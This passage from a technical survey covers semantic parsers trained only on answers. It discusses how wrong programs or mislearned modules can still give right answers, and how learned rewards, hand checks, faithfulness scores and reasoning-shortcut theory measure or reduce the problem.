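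The inverse parser alone accounts for 0.03 of the 0.92 points gained on GraphQuestions and 0.7 of the 5.2 points gained on SPADES. The rest came when the lexicon was added. The experiment doesn't show how much the lexicon would have helped without the inverse parser, so the contribution of reconstruction remains uncertain.

*A Mutual Information Maximization Approach for the Spurious Solution Problem* (2021) describes a later method that also trains a model to reconstruct the question. In experiments on four question-answering datasets, the method improved the accuracy of both the answers and the solutions that led to them.

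### Learning how much each match should count

The methods so far fix in advance what a good match looks like. Agarwal and colleagues let the data decide how much each kind of match matters. They described each program and question by 11 features, collected in a vector *f*, and gave every answer-correct program an extra reward:

R_φ(*z*) = *R*(*z*) · (φ · *f*(*x*, *z*)).

The features include the share of the question's names, numbers and dates that the program uses, how well its columns match the question, and the program's length. The vector φ holds one weight per feature. The factor *R*(*z*) gives zero to any program with a wrong answer, however well its words match the question.

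Training adjusts φ using questions set aside for validation. Each step calculates how an update with the current φ would change the parser, and how a small change in φ would affect the updated parser's success on the validation questions. It then moves φ in the direction that improves that success. This relies on the assumption that a parser trained on spurious programs will do worse on new questions.

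The learned weights favoured short programs that used more of the names, numbers and dates in the question. Agarwal and colleagues separated the effect of the new reward from the effect of the equal-weights search described earlier.

| Method | WikiTableQuestions | WikiSQL |
|---|---|---|
| MAPO | 42.9% | 72.4% |
| With the equal-weights search | 43.3% | 74.2% |
| With the search and the learned reward | 44.1% | 74.8% |

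The reward added 0.8 points on WikiTableQuestions and 0.6 on WikiSQL, where most of the gain came from the better search. In the maze experiment, a learned reward raised the success rate on new mazes from 69.8% to 74.5%, recovering about a fifth of the loss caused by the spurious routes.

The paper's examples show errors that the learned reward can correct. For "What tree is the most dense in India?", the parser trained with MAPO returned the densest tree in the table, which happened to be in India, while the parser trained with the learned reward first selected the trees in India.

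But validation also relies on answers. If a spurious reading such as taking the first row works on most tables, it will also do well on the validation questions, so the learned reward is unlikely to discourage it.

### When words and program parts don't match

The methods mostly use wording to choose among programs that already give the right answer. Using the same clues to choose answers to new questions works less well. When Misra and colleagues built the critique score into the parser, accuracy fell. Agarwal and colleagues used their 11 features to rerank a trained parser's candidates, and test accuracy on WikiTableQuestions fell by 3.0 points. Reranking with the parser's own probabilities included raised accuracy by 0.2 points, still less than the 0.8-point gain from using the features as a training reward. They point out that reranking also has to separate right answers from wrong ones,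 while the training reward only has to compare programs with right answers.

Structured attention remains active when the parser answers new questions, and it helped there. The parser learns which stretch of text suits each slot, so the question and the program don't need to use the same words. This suggests that the problem is rewarding literal matches, although no experiment compares the two approaches in the same parser.

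Literal matching fails when a question leaves an operation unstated. On the race table, "How long did the athlete take to win in Finland?" is answered by an entry in the Time column. To answer "How long was it between the first win and the last?", a program must subtract the years of the two wins, 2007 − 2003 = 4, but the question mentions neither the Year column nor subtraction. Rewarding a parser for translating "how long" the same way in both questions would penalise one of the correct programs.

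Correct programs for questions about open tables often include operations that no word in the question triggers, so Pasupat and Liang's floating parser allows them. Requiring a trigger for every operation would rule out some correct programs along with the spurious ones.

A matching word can even support the wrong program. To answer "Who was the first oldest living president?", the parser trained with MAPO used an operator called *first* to take the first row of the table. This works only if the table lists the presidents in the right order. The correct program uses the minimum operator to find the earliest date in a column that records when each person became the oldest living president. Simply pairing "first" with *first* would therefore favour the spurious program, but the column name shares several words with the question and supports the correct one.

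The next table compares how much the methods depend on knowledge that people supplied.

| Method | Hand-made knowledge | Where the method uses wording |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency reward (Gupta and colleagues) | 11 sets of equivalent phrases and a suitable program language | training reward |
| Abstract examples (Goldman and colleagues) | 25 word mappings and programs for 106 abstract sentences | initial training and search |
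| Policy shaping (Misra and colleagues) | 40 word pairs | search during training |
| Structured attention (Wang and colleagues) | rules for slots and alignments | the parser itself |
| Inverse parser (Cheng and Lapata) | a lexicon of phrases, relations and entities for most of the gain | initial training and updates |
| Learned reward (Agarwal and colleagues) | 11 features, with learned weights | training reward |

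These lists are much smaller than a full set of annotated programs, but some of them fit only one dataset. The 25 mappings for NLVR would be useless for a table of medals. The 40 pairs of common English words transfer more easily because they describe operations such as taking a maximum, while column names are matched directly to words in the question. Direct matching fails when the question and the table use different words, as with "where" and the column Venue.

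Hand-made lists can also build in one reading of a disputed phrase without anyone testing that choice. Gupta and colleagues put "are 2 blue squares" and "are only 2 blue squares" in the same set of equivalent phrases. The reward therefore encourages the parser to give both the same program, although the first can also mean "at least two", which is how Goldman and colleagues read such sentences.

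## How often right answers come from wrong programs

Researchers have mostly judged these remedies by accuracy, which counts right answers regardless of the programs that produced them. To find out how many of those programs are spurious, someone has to read them or run them on other data. The published figures range from a few per cent to nearly 100%, partly because they measure two different things.

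Two measures of how often right answers come from wrong programs can give very different results. The first is the share of spurious programs among the answer-correct candidates that a search finds for a question. The second is the *spurious rate* of a trained parser, the share of its right answers that come from spurious programs. Suppose a search finds one correct program and 99 spurious ones for each of 100 questions, so 99% of the candidates are spurious. If the trained parser answers all 100 questions correctly and uses the correct program for 80 of them, its spurious rate is only 20%.

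### Spurious programs among the candidates

SCONE is an extreme case. Guu and colleagues found at least 1,600 programs per example that gave the right answer, and almost all of them were spurious. There are so many because a program can describe each person and place in several ways, and each further instruction multiplies the choices. If 40 programs produce the right change for one instruction and 40 do so for the next, there are 40 × 40 = 1,600 programs for the pair. Only a few of these refer to the people and places the way the instructions do.

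This share depends heavily on the search. Allowing longer programs usually adds spurious candidates, even if the trained parser would never use them. The share therefore reflects how hard the learning problem is, while judging how well training solved it requires checking the programs the parser actually produces.

### Programs checked by hand

*HiTab* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2021) measured the spurious rate of several trained parsers. Its dataset has 10,672 questions about 3,597 tables from statistical reports and Wikipedia. Nearly all the tables have nested headings. For example, in a table on how US graduate students paid for their studies, the columns are divided into master's and doctoral students, and each group is divided into numbers and percentages. The rows are nested in a similar way. A program selects part of a table by its headings, then applies an operation such as taking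 the maximum or a difference.

Cheng and colleagues trained the same parser with three methods, each with answers alone and then with some extra annotations. The last column of the table is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the accuracy by the share of right answers that did not come from spurious programs (for example, 43.5% × 0.81 ≈ 35%).

| Training method | Extra annotations | Right answers on development questions | Spurious rate | Questions answered with a correct program |
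|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | no | 42.7% | 39.3% | 26% |
| MML | no | 38.9% | 22.7% | 30% |
| Memory Augmented Policy Optimization (MAPO) | no | 43.5% | 19.0% | 35% |
| REINFORCE | yes | 44.0% | 23.9% | 33% |
| MML | yes | 45.4% | 10.3% | 41% |
| MAPO | yes | 44.8% | 10.7% | 40% |

To get the spurious rates, Cheng and colleagues wrote programs by hand for 150 randomly chosen development questions. They define the rate as the percentage of cases in which a wrong program gives the right answer, but do not state the denominator. It is probably the number of these questions that the parser answered correctly. For instance, 10.3% fits 7 wrong programs among 68 right answers, and 68 out of 150 is close to that parser's accuracy of 45.4%. The denominator can't be all 150 questions, because no whole number out of 150 gives 19.0%, 10.3% or 23.9%.

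If so, the rates are rough. With about 65 right answers, a rate of 19% has a margin of error of about ten points, so the difference between MAPO and MML could easily be due to chance. The rate for REINFORCE is about twice that for MAPO, a difference that is harder to explain by chance. REINFORCE probably answered fewer questions with a correct program than either MML or MAPO, even though its accuracy was higher than MML's and nearly as high as MAPO's.

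Most of the spurious programs followed two patterns. In the first, several cells contain the right answer and the program reads the wrong cell. In the table about graduate students, the Department of Defense supports 2.5% of doctoral students, and "other" federal sources support another 2.5%. A program that reads the cell for "other" sources gives the right number for a question about the Department of Defense.

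The second pattern involves superlatives. Research assistantships are the most common of the five kinds of support listed in one part of the table. A program that compares only the last three kinds also returns research assistantships, because the largest of the five values happens to be among those three.

The extra annotations address both patterns. Annotators had linked words in the sentences the questions were based on to table cells, and had recorded the calculation that produced each answer. These notes indicate which headings, region and operations a program should use, but not the whole program. Cheng and colleagues kept a candidate only if it met at least two of these conditions, which reduced the average number of programs per question that gave the right answer from 6.12 to 2.13. During training, a program earned an extra reward of 0.2 for each condition it met.

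MML gained the most because it depends heavily on the quality of the candidates. Its test accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.1%. With REINFORCE, accuracy understated the improvement. It rose by only 1.3 points on both the development and test questions, while the estimated share of development questions answered with a correct program rose by about seven points.

### Which words a parser relies on

Another way to detect spurious programs is to examine how a parser chooses them. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) does this for Neural Programmer, a parser trained on the answers in WikiTableQuestions. Neural Programmer builds a program in four steps, choosing an operator and a column at each step. To find the person with the lowest score, for example, it can select all rows in the first two steps, then pick the row with the minimum score, and then print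 the name.

Neural Programmer answered "Which nation earned the most gold medals?" without using the maximum operator. Its program left out the last row of the table, took the first remaining row and printed the nation. This gave the right answer because the table listed the nations in order of gold medals.

Mudrakarta and colleagues used a method called *integrated gradients* to see which words led to this choice. It starts with an empty question *x*′ and moves in small steps to the real question *x*. At each step it measures how much a small change in each part of the input would change the probability *F* of the chosen operator. The contribution of part *i* is

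(*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα,

where α runs from 0 for the empty question to 1 for the real one. The contributions add up to the total change in the operator's probability.

With an empty question, the parser chose the maximum operator for this table. With the real question, it chose the first-row operator instead. The word "gold" contributed 0.98 to this change and "most" contributed −0.62, so the choice of operator was not due to the word that should have indicated a maximum. The largest contribution, 1.96, came from an extra input that marks matches between the question and the column names. The other inputs made smaller negative contributions, bringing the total to 0.99, so the first-row operator's probability rose from almost 0 to almost 1.

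Mudrakarta and colleagues then tested the trained parser on altered inputs, without retraining it.

| Change | Accuracy on validation questions |
|---|---|
| None | 33.5% |
| Common words such as "the" and "at" removed | 28.5% |
| Tables altered by Pasupat and Liang's method | 23% |
| "In not a lot of words" added before the question | 20.6% |
| The same phrase added after the question | 10.0% |
| Right answer required with each of four empty phrases, before and after | 3.3% |

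The empty phrases contained words that the attributions had linked to particular operators. "Not", for example, often led the parser to choose the operators for the next row, the last row or a minimum. Phrases without these words, like "please answer", lowered accuracy much less, to 27.1% even when the parser had to answer every variation correctly.

The parser also ignored much of the wording. It kept more than half of its original accuracy when given only the column matches and five items: "many", "number", "after", "total" and a marker for words that match a table entry. On average, 36.9% of the operators it selected were the same as for an empty question about the same table.

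The altered tables are the closest equivalent to a spurious rate. Accuracy fell by 10.5 points, or almost a third of the original right answers, which shows that many right answers depended on how the original tables were arranged. The fall is not an exact count of spurious programs, because Neural Programmer also reads the table when it chooses a program and may choose a different one after the change. Some answers may also have become right by luck.

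### Programs about photographs

The problem also occurs when a language model writes programs to answer questions about photographs. These programs are usually short pieces of Python that call other models, for example to find objects or check their colour. Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had people examine 100 programs written by CodeLlama-7B that had correctly answered questions from GQA, a dataset of such questions, in *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming*.

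The abstract reports that 33% of the programs were incorrect. The introduction gives 33% as the share of *correct* programs, but this looks like a slip, because it also reports that 70% of the incorrect programs, or 23% of the total, needed major rewriting. Those figures match if 33% of the programs were incorrect; if 67% were, the share of the total would be 47%. About one in three programs that gave right answers was therefore spurious.

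To make right answers from wrong programs less common, Panagopoulou and colleagues generated images as tests. A language model describes possible images and gives the expected answer for each, and an image generator draws them. The system then runs several candidate programs on the images and uses the one that passes the most tests. For "Are there any plastic tables in the picture?", one program answered yes if it found anything plastic or any table. It passed three of five tests, while a program that checked whether a table was plastic passed all five.

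In the supplement to the published version, *ViUniT* (2025), two experienced programmers graded GQA programs obtained with and without this selection step. With it, the share of fully correct programs rose from 77% to 86%, and the share of incorrect ones fell from 14% to 5%. These shares aren't directly comparable to the 33%, because the supplement grades partly correct programs separately and does not state that all the programs had given right answers. The graders also often disagreed about the exact grade.

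Three people checked 300 of the tests and found that the expected answer was right for only about 75% of the images. The most common problem was that the generator had left out an object. Selecting programs by their results on several images can still help, because a program that ignores part of the question tends to fail more tests than one that follows the whole question.

### SQL queries that match by accident

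Accidental matches in SQL often come from something missing in the query. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) describes a query that should select only employees who earn more than 50,000 but omits that condition. It still returns the right result if all the relevant employees in the test database earn more than that. In a case from *The Stochastic Shift* (2026), a query lacked the instruction to remove duplicates but returned the right result because the database contained no duplicates.

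Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*. Four language models specialised in SQL each answered 508 questions from a paraphrased part of the Spider dataset three times. Of the 6,096 answers, 5,211 matched the annotated query's result on the original database. Of these, 521, or 10%, failed on at least one database in the distilled test suites of Zhong and colleagues. As a share of all questions, these failures ranged from 3.35% to 11.02% across the models.

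But many of these 521 queries were not really wrong. Liu and colleagues had an AI model review them in two independent passes, with a third to settle disagreements. It classified only 26.1% as real errors, such as grouping people by name when two people can share one. For 37.4%, the question was too vague to decide between the two queries. For another 20.5%, the mistake was probably in the annotated query, and 15.9% failed only because the test data were unrealistic. By this count, 136 of the 5,211 accepted answers, or 2.6%, came from queries that were wrong but matched by accident.

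A query that passes on many databases can still be wrong. Two SQL experts judged every distinct answer from one run of two of the models, without seeing the annotated queries or the test results. Among the answers that passed the whole test suite, they judged 17.7% wrong for one model and 15.1% for the other. A wrong query can match the annotated one on every database if both contain the same mistake. For example, one annotated query answers a question about the youngest dog by finding the youngest pet of any kind.

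Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the questions have a defective annotated query, with a range of 12.2% to 22.8%. Together with the experts' judgements, this suggests that accidental matches are only a small part of the wrong queries that pass on the original database. Testing on more databases can reveal accidental matches but not errors in the annotated query, because that query supplies the answers treated as correct.

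### What the remedies achieved

Nobody has tracked how the spurious rate changes from one remedy to the next for parsers trained on answers, so accuracy is the main evidence of progress. Accuracy on WikiTableQuestions has barely improved. Among the parsers without outside training data that Lee and colleagues list, test accuracy was 43.7% in 2017 and 44.8% in 2023, with results in between ranging from 43.1% to 44.5%. The gain of 1.1 points is about 48 more right answers on the 4,344 test questions. Sampling error alone gives each accuracy a margin of about 1.5 points.

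Progress on NLVR was much larger. Average four-image consistency on the two test sets rose from 64.5% for Goldman and colleagues' parser in 2018 to 75.2% for Lee and colleagues' in 2023. With 532 test sentences, the gain is too large to be due to chance. Better ways of rejecting spurious programs explain only part of it, because redesigning the program language and widening the search helped more than Lee and colleagues' majority vote did.

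Progress on WikiTableQuestions has been slow partly because many errors have causes other than spurious programs, such as odd table layouts, missing operations, or names and numbers that the parser fails to recognise. Removing spurious programs from the training data doesn't help with these.

Scores on NLVR also expose spurious programs better than scores on WikiTableQuestions do. NLVR tests each sentence on four pictures, so a parser that replaces a spurious program with a correct one will often score higher. WikiTableQuestions tests each question on only one table, so if a parser already gets the right answer by luck, learning the correct program doesn't raise its score, as the results for REINFORCE on *HiTab* illustrate. The remedies may therefore have improved programs on WikiTableQuestions more than the accuracies suggest, but confirming this would require checking these parsers' programs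 by hand.

The remedies may also have removed too few spurious programs. For example, the filter setting that gave Lee and colleagues their best NLVR parser left more than half of the spurious programs in place. Most remedies can use only the questions and answers already in the training data, which may not contain enough information to identify the correct program.

Results with additional information support this explanation. The extra annotations in *HiTab* raised test accuracy with MML by 8.4 points, although they may also have helped in ways other than removing spurious programs. Mudrakarta and colleagues note that using altered tables in training raised the accuracy of Krishnamurthy and colleagues' parser for WikiTableQuestions by 7%. Both gains are much larger than the 1.1 points separating the parsers of 2017 and 2023.

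### Whether a right answer is enough

One could object that users want answers and rarely look at the program. This is a good argument for a single question about a table that won't change, because a program that is right by luck does no harm there and a more accurate parser is more useful than a less accurate one with more faithful programs. Test accuracy also already penalises many spurious programs, because the test tables are new to the parser and most coincidences don't carry over to them.

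Some coincidences in the training tables, however, also hold in the test tables, such as the winner being listed first, because both sets come from the same source. Neural Programmer was less accurate on altered tables, which suggests that its accuracy on the original test predicts its performance only for users whose tables have a similar layout.

The objection is weakest when people reuse a program. A company might run the same query for a monthly report, and the query that doesn't remove duplicates would give the right answer until the first duplicate appears. The answer would then be wrong with no sign of an error in the output, and the earlier right answers would have given people a reason to trust it.

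How much a wrong program matters depends on its fault. In the comparison of GQA programs, the most common fault after selection by tests was a missing safety check, such as using the first object in a list without making sure the list contained any. Such programs usually still gave right answers on new images. But a program that looks for any table when the question is about plastic ones will fail when an image contains a wooden table.

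## Right programs with wrong intermediate steps

When a program's operations are fixed pieces of code, "count" always counts, so a person can find mistakes by reading the program. For example, they can see that it looks for any table when the question is about plastic ones. Some systems learn the operations as well. These systems can run the correct program and give the right answer even though the intermediate steps don't do what their names suggest.

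### Operations that are neural networks

*Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) described such a system for questions about images. Each operation in a *neural module network* is a small neural network, or module, that passes its output to the next one. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", two modules produce heat maps of the image, one for red shapes and one for circles. A third module shifts the circle map upwards, a fourth finds where the shifted map overlaps with the red shapes, and a fifth converts the result into yes or no.

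A ready-made grammar parser determines which modules a question needs and how to connect them. Training then adjusts all the modules together to make the right answers more likely, and only this training determines what each module does. Andreas and colleagues stress that the modules' names are only a convenience. The module for cats starts out no better at recognising cats than couches, and the module called "and" could learn to compute a union instead of an intersection.

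They expected the modules to specialise anyway because many questions share them. A cat module that responds to couches will give wrong answers to other questions about cats, just as other examples can correct a semantic parser's reading of "yellow hat". They tested this on 244 yes-or-no questions about 15,616 images of coloured shapes. The network answered 90.6% correctly, compared with 63.0% for always giving the more common answer. In the published examples, the modules did what their names suggest.

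For photographs, they added a second network that guesses an answer from the question alone, such as "brown" for the colour of a bear. This raised accuracy from 42.7% to 54.8%, so the modules alone didn't produce all the right answers. In *Learning to Reason* (2017), Hu, Andreas and colleagues replaced the ready-made parser with a network that learns to choose and connect the modules.

### Modules for reading

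Questions in DROP, a reading test, often require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph of text. In *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text*, Gupta, Lin and colleagues (2019) built modules for about a quarter of DROP. For "Who kicked the longest field goal in the second quarter?", *find* should mark every field goal in the paragraph, *filter* should keep those from the second quarter, *find-max-num* should pick the longest, and *relocate* should go from that field goal to its kicker.

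The modules output probabilities instead of definite choices, so training can adjust them in small steps. For example, *find-max-num* computes the probability that each number is the largest of three random draws from its input. Suppose the input gives probabilities of 0.5 to 20 yards, 0.3 to 30 yards and 0.2 to 45 yards. The largest of three draws is 45 with probability 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49, 30 with probability 0.8³ − 0.5³ ≈ 0.39, and 20 with probability 0.5³ ≈ 0.13, so the longest distance is now the most probable.

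Training maximises the probability of the right answer,

P(*y* | *x*, *w*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *z*, *w*) · *p*(*z* | *x*), summed over the programs *z* in the beam.

This formula replaces *R*(*z*), which was 0 or 1 in the earlier one, with the probability that the modules produce the answer when they run the program. With fixed operations, training can only shift probability from one program to another. Here it can also change the operations until a wrong program gives the right answer. If the parser leaves out *filter* and *find-max-num* in the question about the longest field goal, training pushes *find* towards marking only the longest field goal in the second quarter. The altered module then gives misleading feedback about which programs work, so the parser also learns to favour wrong programs.

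Modules can return wrong outputs even when the program is correct. The answer to "How many yards was the shortest goal?" gives the length of only one goal. The module *find-num* should return the lengths of all the goals, but the program gives the same answer if *find-num* returns only the shortest.

Gupta and colleagues added two kinds of guidance. The first steered modules toward numbers, dates and participants within ten words of the event they belonged to. This raised the F1 score of a version without a pretrained language model from 57.3 to 73.1. The second used simple patterns to generate programs for 10% of the training questions and module outputs for 5%. For example, for a question about the longest touchdown, they took the number closest to each mention of "touchdown" as the expected output of *find-num*. With the pretrained language model BERT, the full system scored 77.4, slightly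 better than the 76.5 of the best system without modules.

They left out the other questions in DROP partly to protect the modules. When the available modules can't express a question, training still adjusts the modules in the chosen program to produce the question's answer, which makes them worse at their intended tasks. *Teaching Neural Module Networks to Do Arithmetic* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) later added modules for addition and subtraction to the system.

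### "All the dogs are black"

Researchers had mostly judged the modules by looking at a few examples. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) measured *module-wise faithfulness*, or how closely each module's output matches the result of the operation it is named for.

In one example, the sentence "All the dogs are black" is paired with an image of two dogs, only one of which is black. The correct program counts the output of *find[dogs]*, counts what remains after *filter[black]*, and checks whether the two numbers are equal. The counts should be 2 and 1, so the sentence is false. A basic module network also answered "false", but its *find* module missed one of the dogs because it was already performing the *filter* step.

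That mistake alone would have made both counts 1 and the answer "true". But the output of *filter* was also wrong, so the final answer was still right. With other sentences, the answer can be right after only one mistake, as the next table shows for the same image and the sentence "There is one black dog".

| Step | Intended output | Output if *find* also filters |
|---|---|---|
| *find[dogs]* | both dogs | the black dog |
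| *filter[black]* | the black dog | the black dog |
| *count* | 1 | 1 |

The answer is the same for both columns, so it can't be used to tell them apart. This is also the case for "All the dogs are black" when the sentence is true, because looking for black dogs then finds all the dogs.

### Faithfulness on images

Subramanian and colleagues used NLVR2, a successor to NLVR in which each sentence describes a pair of photographs. They supplied the correct program for every sentence, both in training and when measuring faithfulness, so parsing errors could not affect the results. Counting spurious programs, as was done for *HiTab*, would have revealed no problems with these systems.

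An object detector proposes 36 boxes per image, and each module gives every box a probability of belonging to its output. For 536 sentences, annotators drew the boxes that each module should have selected. A box with a probability above 0.5 counts as right if the area it shares with an annotated box is more than half the area the two cover together. The faithfulness score is the per-sentence F1 score, averaged over all sentences. Even perfect modules could reach only 0.89, since the detector sometimes proposes no suitable box.

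| Version | Right answers | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Network without modules | 71.7% | – |
| Flexible *count* | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| *count* adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| *count* with few parameters | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Same, other words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Same, *find* and *filter* pretrained | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Same, both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The flexible *count* module receives the visual features of the boxes, so it can learn to recognise objects itself. In one example, *find* gave most boxes meaningless probabilities, yet *count* correctly returned three. Training on answers does little to correct *find* in such cases.

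The second version of *count* adds up the probabilities it receives, so it can return the right number only if the earlier modules provide suitable probabilities. But overlapping boxes can make it count one object twice, and 20 boxes with a probability of 5% each add one nonexistent object to the count. The third version, which has fewer than 300 parameters, learns to discount overlapping and unlikely boxes, but it still has no access to the image.

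A module can also use information from words it wasn't meant to use. Modern language models represent each word in a way that reflects the rest of the sentence, so in "red car" the representation of "car" may already contain "red". The module *find[car]* can then select only red cars, which leaves *filter[red]* nothing to remove. To prevent this, Subramanian and colleagues hid all words except the ones a module was supposed to use. In a sentence about llamas eating, *find[llamas]* had selected none of the llamas, presumably because the representation of "llamas" included "eating" and these llamas weren't eating. With the other words hidden, it selected the right boxes.

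The last change was to pretrain *find* and *filter* on questions from GQA, for which the object locations were known. Together, the changes raised faithfulness from 0.11 to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

A module can score low even when no other module has taken over its work. The average score for *find[dogs]* was 0.71, but for safety pins, which are rare in the data, it was 0.05. The module may not recognise them. Boxes that narrowly miss the required overlap also lower the score. When Subramanian and colleagues stopped counting boxes that touched an annotated one as errors, the best version's score rose to 0.62 and the flexible version's to 0.25. The size of the gap depends on the scoring method, but the flexible version came last under all four methods they tried.

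### Faithfulness on text

For 215 questions from DROP, annotators marked the stretches of text that each module should select. The measure here is a loss, so lower is better:

L = −Σ log(probability that the module gives to stretch *i*), summed over the marked stretches.

Suppose a paragraph mentions two touchdowns. If *find* gives each a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 1.39 with natural logarithms, the lowest possible value because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. If it gives 0.98 to the longer touchdown and 0.01 to the other, the loss is about 4.63, even though the answer to a question about the longest touchdown may be the same.

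Subramanian and colleagues trained these systems on all of DROP. Some versions also had annotated programs for 4,000 training questions, but the researchers gave every version the correct programs when they measured faithfulness.

| Version | Answer F1 | Faithfulness loss |
|---|---|---|
| No annotated programs, with a bypass module | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| No annotated programs, without the bypass | 60.8 | 6.9 |
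| Annotated programs | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| Annotated programs and module outputs | 65.7 | 6.5 |
| Same, without sorting and comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 |

Annotated programs alone did not make the modules faithful. Adding expected outputs for *find-num* and *find-date* reduced the loss from 11.2 to 6.5 and slightly improved the answers. Modules without such supervision also improved, such as *find*, whose loss fell from 13.7 to 7.6.

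Removing operations has the opposite effect. Without *find-max-num*, the program for the longest touchdown is just *find[touchdown]*, so *find* has to pick the longest one itself. Removing the sorting and comparison modules raised the loss from 6.5 to 8.4.

The bypass module predicts the answer directly from the text. It raises the answer score by helping with questions that the other modules can't express, but it harms those modules. They get no training whenever the parser chooses the bypass, and the network that reads the text learns to do the reasoning itself before any module runs.

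### Faithful modules and new programs

Subramanian and colleagues found that, on images, more faithful systems did no better with new combinations of modules, although one would expect them to. The least faithful system tended to do best. The three tests used programs that were longer than any in training, used *filter* more often, or combined *filter* with a module for relations when no training program had contained both. One possible reason for the result is that every program in this dataset contains *count*, so a flexible *count* module can still do much of the computation itself.

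The result on text was very different. The training questions required maximums and "greater than", while the test questions required minimums and "less than". Subramanian and colleagues supplied the correct programs throughout. The system scored 32.3 F1 on the test questions without supervision of the module outputs and 78.3 with it.

This fits the problem with the shortest goal. If every training question asks for a maximum, *find-num* can learn to return only the largest number, which leaves out the number needed to answer a question about the minimum. Supervision teaches the module to return all the numbers, but it also provides additional information about the text. The experiment is therefore more direct evidence for the value of supervising intermediate steps than for the value of faithfulness itself.

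### When answers don't fix the meaning of a concept

Research on *neuro-symbolic* systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules, has produced a theory of this problem for a simpler case, in which the program is fixed and correct and a network learns only to recognise the *concepts* that the program uses. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) provides the standard example. The input is two images of handwritten digits, and the label is their sum. The system has the rule for addition, but the network must learn to read the digits without labels for the individual images.

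The probability of a label is the sum of the probabilities of all readings that produce it, just as the MML objective sums over programs. A *reasoning shortcut* is a wrong reading of the concepts that still fits the labels perfectly. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) described such shortcuts in systems that learn a series of tasks. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues worked out when they can occur (*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, 2023).

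Let *g* be the true concepts in an example, β the program, and α the function that turns the true concepts into the ones the network reads. The labels are all right if

β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every combination *g* in the training data.

The intended solution is the function that leaves every concept unchanged. The labels and the program fix the meaning of the concepts only if the network can learn no other function that produces the correct labels. This result assumes that the input determines the true concepts and that these determine the label.

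Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the field, give an example with two training sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Suppose the same network reads each image separately, so it reads every 4 the same way. The conditions are then

α(4) + α(5) = 9 and α(3) + α(2) = 5.

Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 10 × 6 = 60 functions fit the data, and 59 of them are shortcuts. One shortcut maps 2 to 4, 3 to 1, 4 to 3 and 5 to 6. It gets both training sums right because 4 + 5 becomes 3 + 6 = 9 and 3 + 2 becomes 1 + 4 = 5, but for 4 + 3 it returns 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 7.

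Two more examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, remove all the shortcuts. The first forces the network to read 5 correctly, which determines 4 through the sum 4 + 5 = 9. The second determines 3, which then determines 2. In general, a network that reads digits separately has no shortcuts if training pairs every digit with itself, since α(*d*) + α(*d*) = 2*d* implies α(*d*) = *d*.

Another remedy is to train on a second task that uses the same concepts. The overview suggests adding products to the two original sums. This leaves four of the 60 functions, rather than only the intended one as the overview states, because swapping 4 and 5 still gives a sum of 9 and a product of 20, and swapping 2 and 3 also changes nothing. The method worked in 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues, who used a different set of three digit pairs. With the DeepProbLog system, they measured a digit F1 score of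 0.0 (out of 100) after training on sums, 37.6 after training on products and 99.8 after training on both.

### Shortcuts despite complete data

Training on every combination of digits doesn't ensure that the network identifies each digit correctly if it processes both images together. It can then read a 4 differently depending on the digit next to it. The network can map each of the ten pairs that add up to 9 to any of those ten pairs and still get the sum right, which allows 10¹⁰ functions for this sum alone.

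In the 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained three neuro-symbolic systems on all 100 pairs of digits and looked at 30 runs per system in which the sums were nearly perfect. The systems learned shortcuts in between 82.9% and 100% of these runs, but in none when they read the digits separately. Hiding the other words from *find* is a similar restriction, because it prevents a module from changing what "car" means from sentence to sentence.

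Reading the digits separately no longer helped when the training data contained only 16 of the 100 pairs, with even digits paired only with even digits and odd with odd. The three systems had F1 scores between 85.1 and 99.3 on the sums, but at most 0.3 on the digits. No single remedy solved the problem for all three. Labelling some of the digits and encouraging the network to use all ten digits about equally often raised the digit score to 88.0 in one system and 98.6 in another, but only to 41.5 in the third.

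Some rules allow shortcuts even when the data is complete and the network reads each input separately. If the label is whether two bits differ, a network can read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still always predict the correct label. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to such symmetries. According to the overview, a task without shortcuts must rule out every swap of two concept values, but this isn't sufficient because a more complicated change may still fit the labels.

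The rule that a self-driving car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian has the same kind of symmetry. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still always stops when it should. But if the same network controls an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are people in the road.

Marconato and colleagues found a similar gap between label and concept scores on real driving images. They trained DeepProbLog to predict four actions, such as stopping or turning left, from 21 concepts. The F1 score was 71.4 for the actions but only 39.4 for the concepts. When they also trained it on labelled concepts, the concept score rose to 60.5, but the action score fell to 68.2.

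Measuring these errors usually requires labelled concepts, which most datasets lack. The overview by Marconato and colleagues describes a way to check for errors without them, by training several networks from different random starts and comparing the concepts they assign to the same inputs. If all the networks predict the labels perfectly but assign different concepts, at least one has learned a shortcut. Matching concepts are weaker evidence that none has, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

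## Answering from tables without a program

A neural module network learns its operations but still follows a program. By 2020, researchers were also training networks to answer questions about tables with little or no program. This removes the need to search for a program that gives the right answer, but spurious procedures are still a problem. A network can also reach the right answer in a wrong way, and then there is little or no program to inspect.

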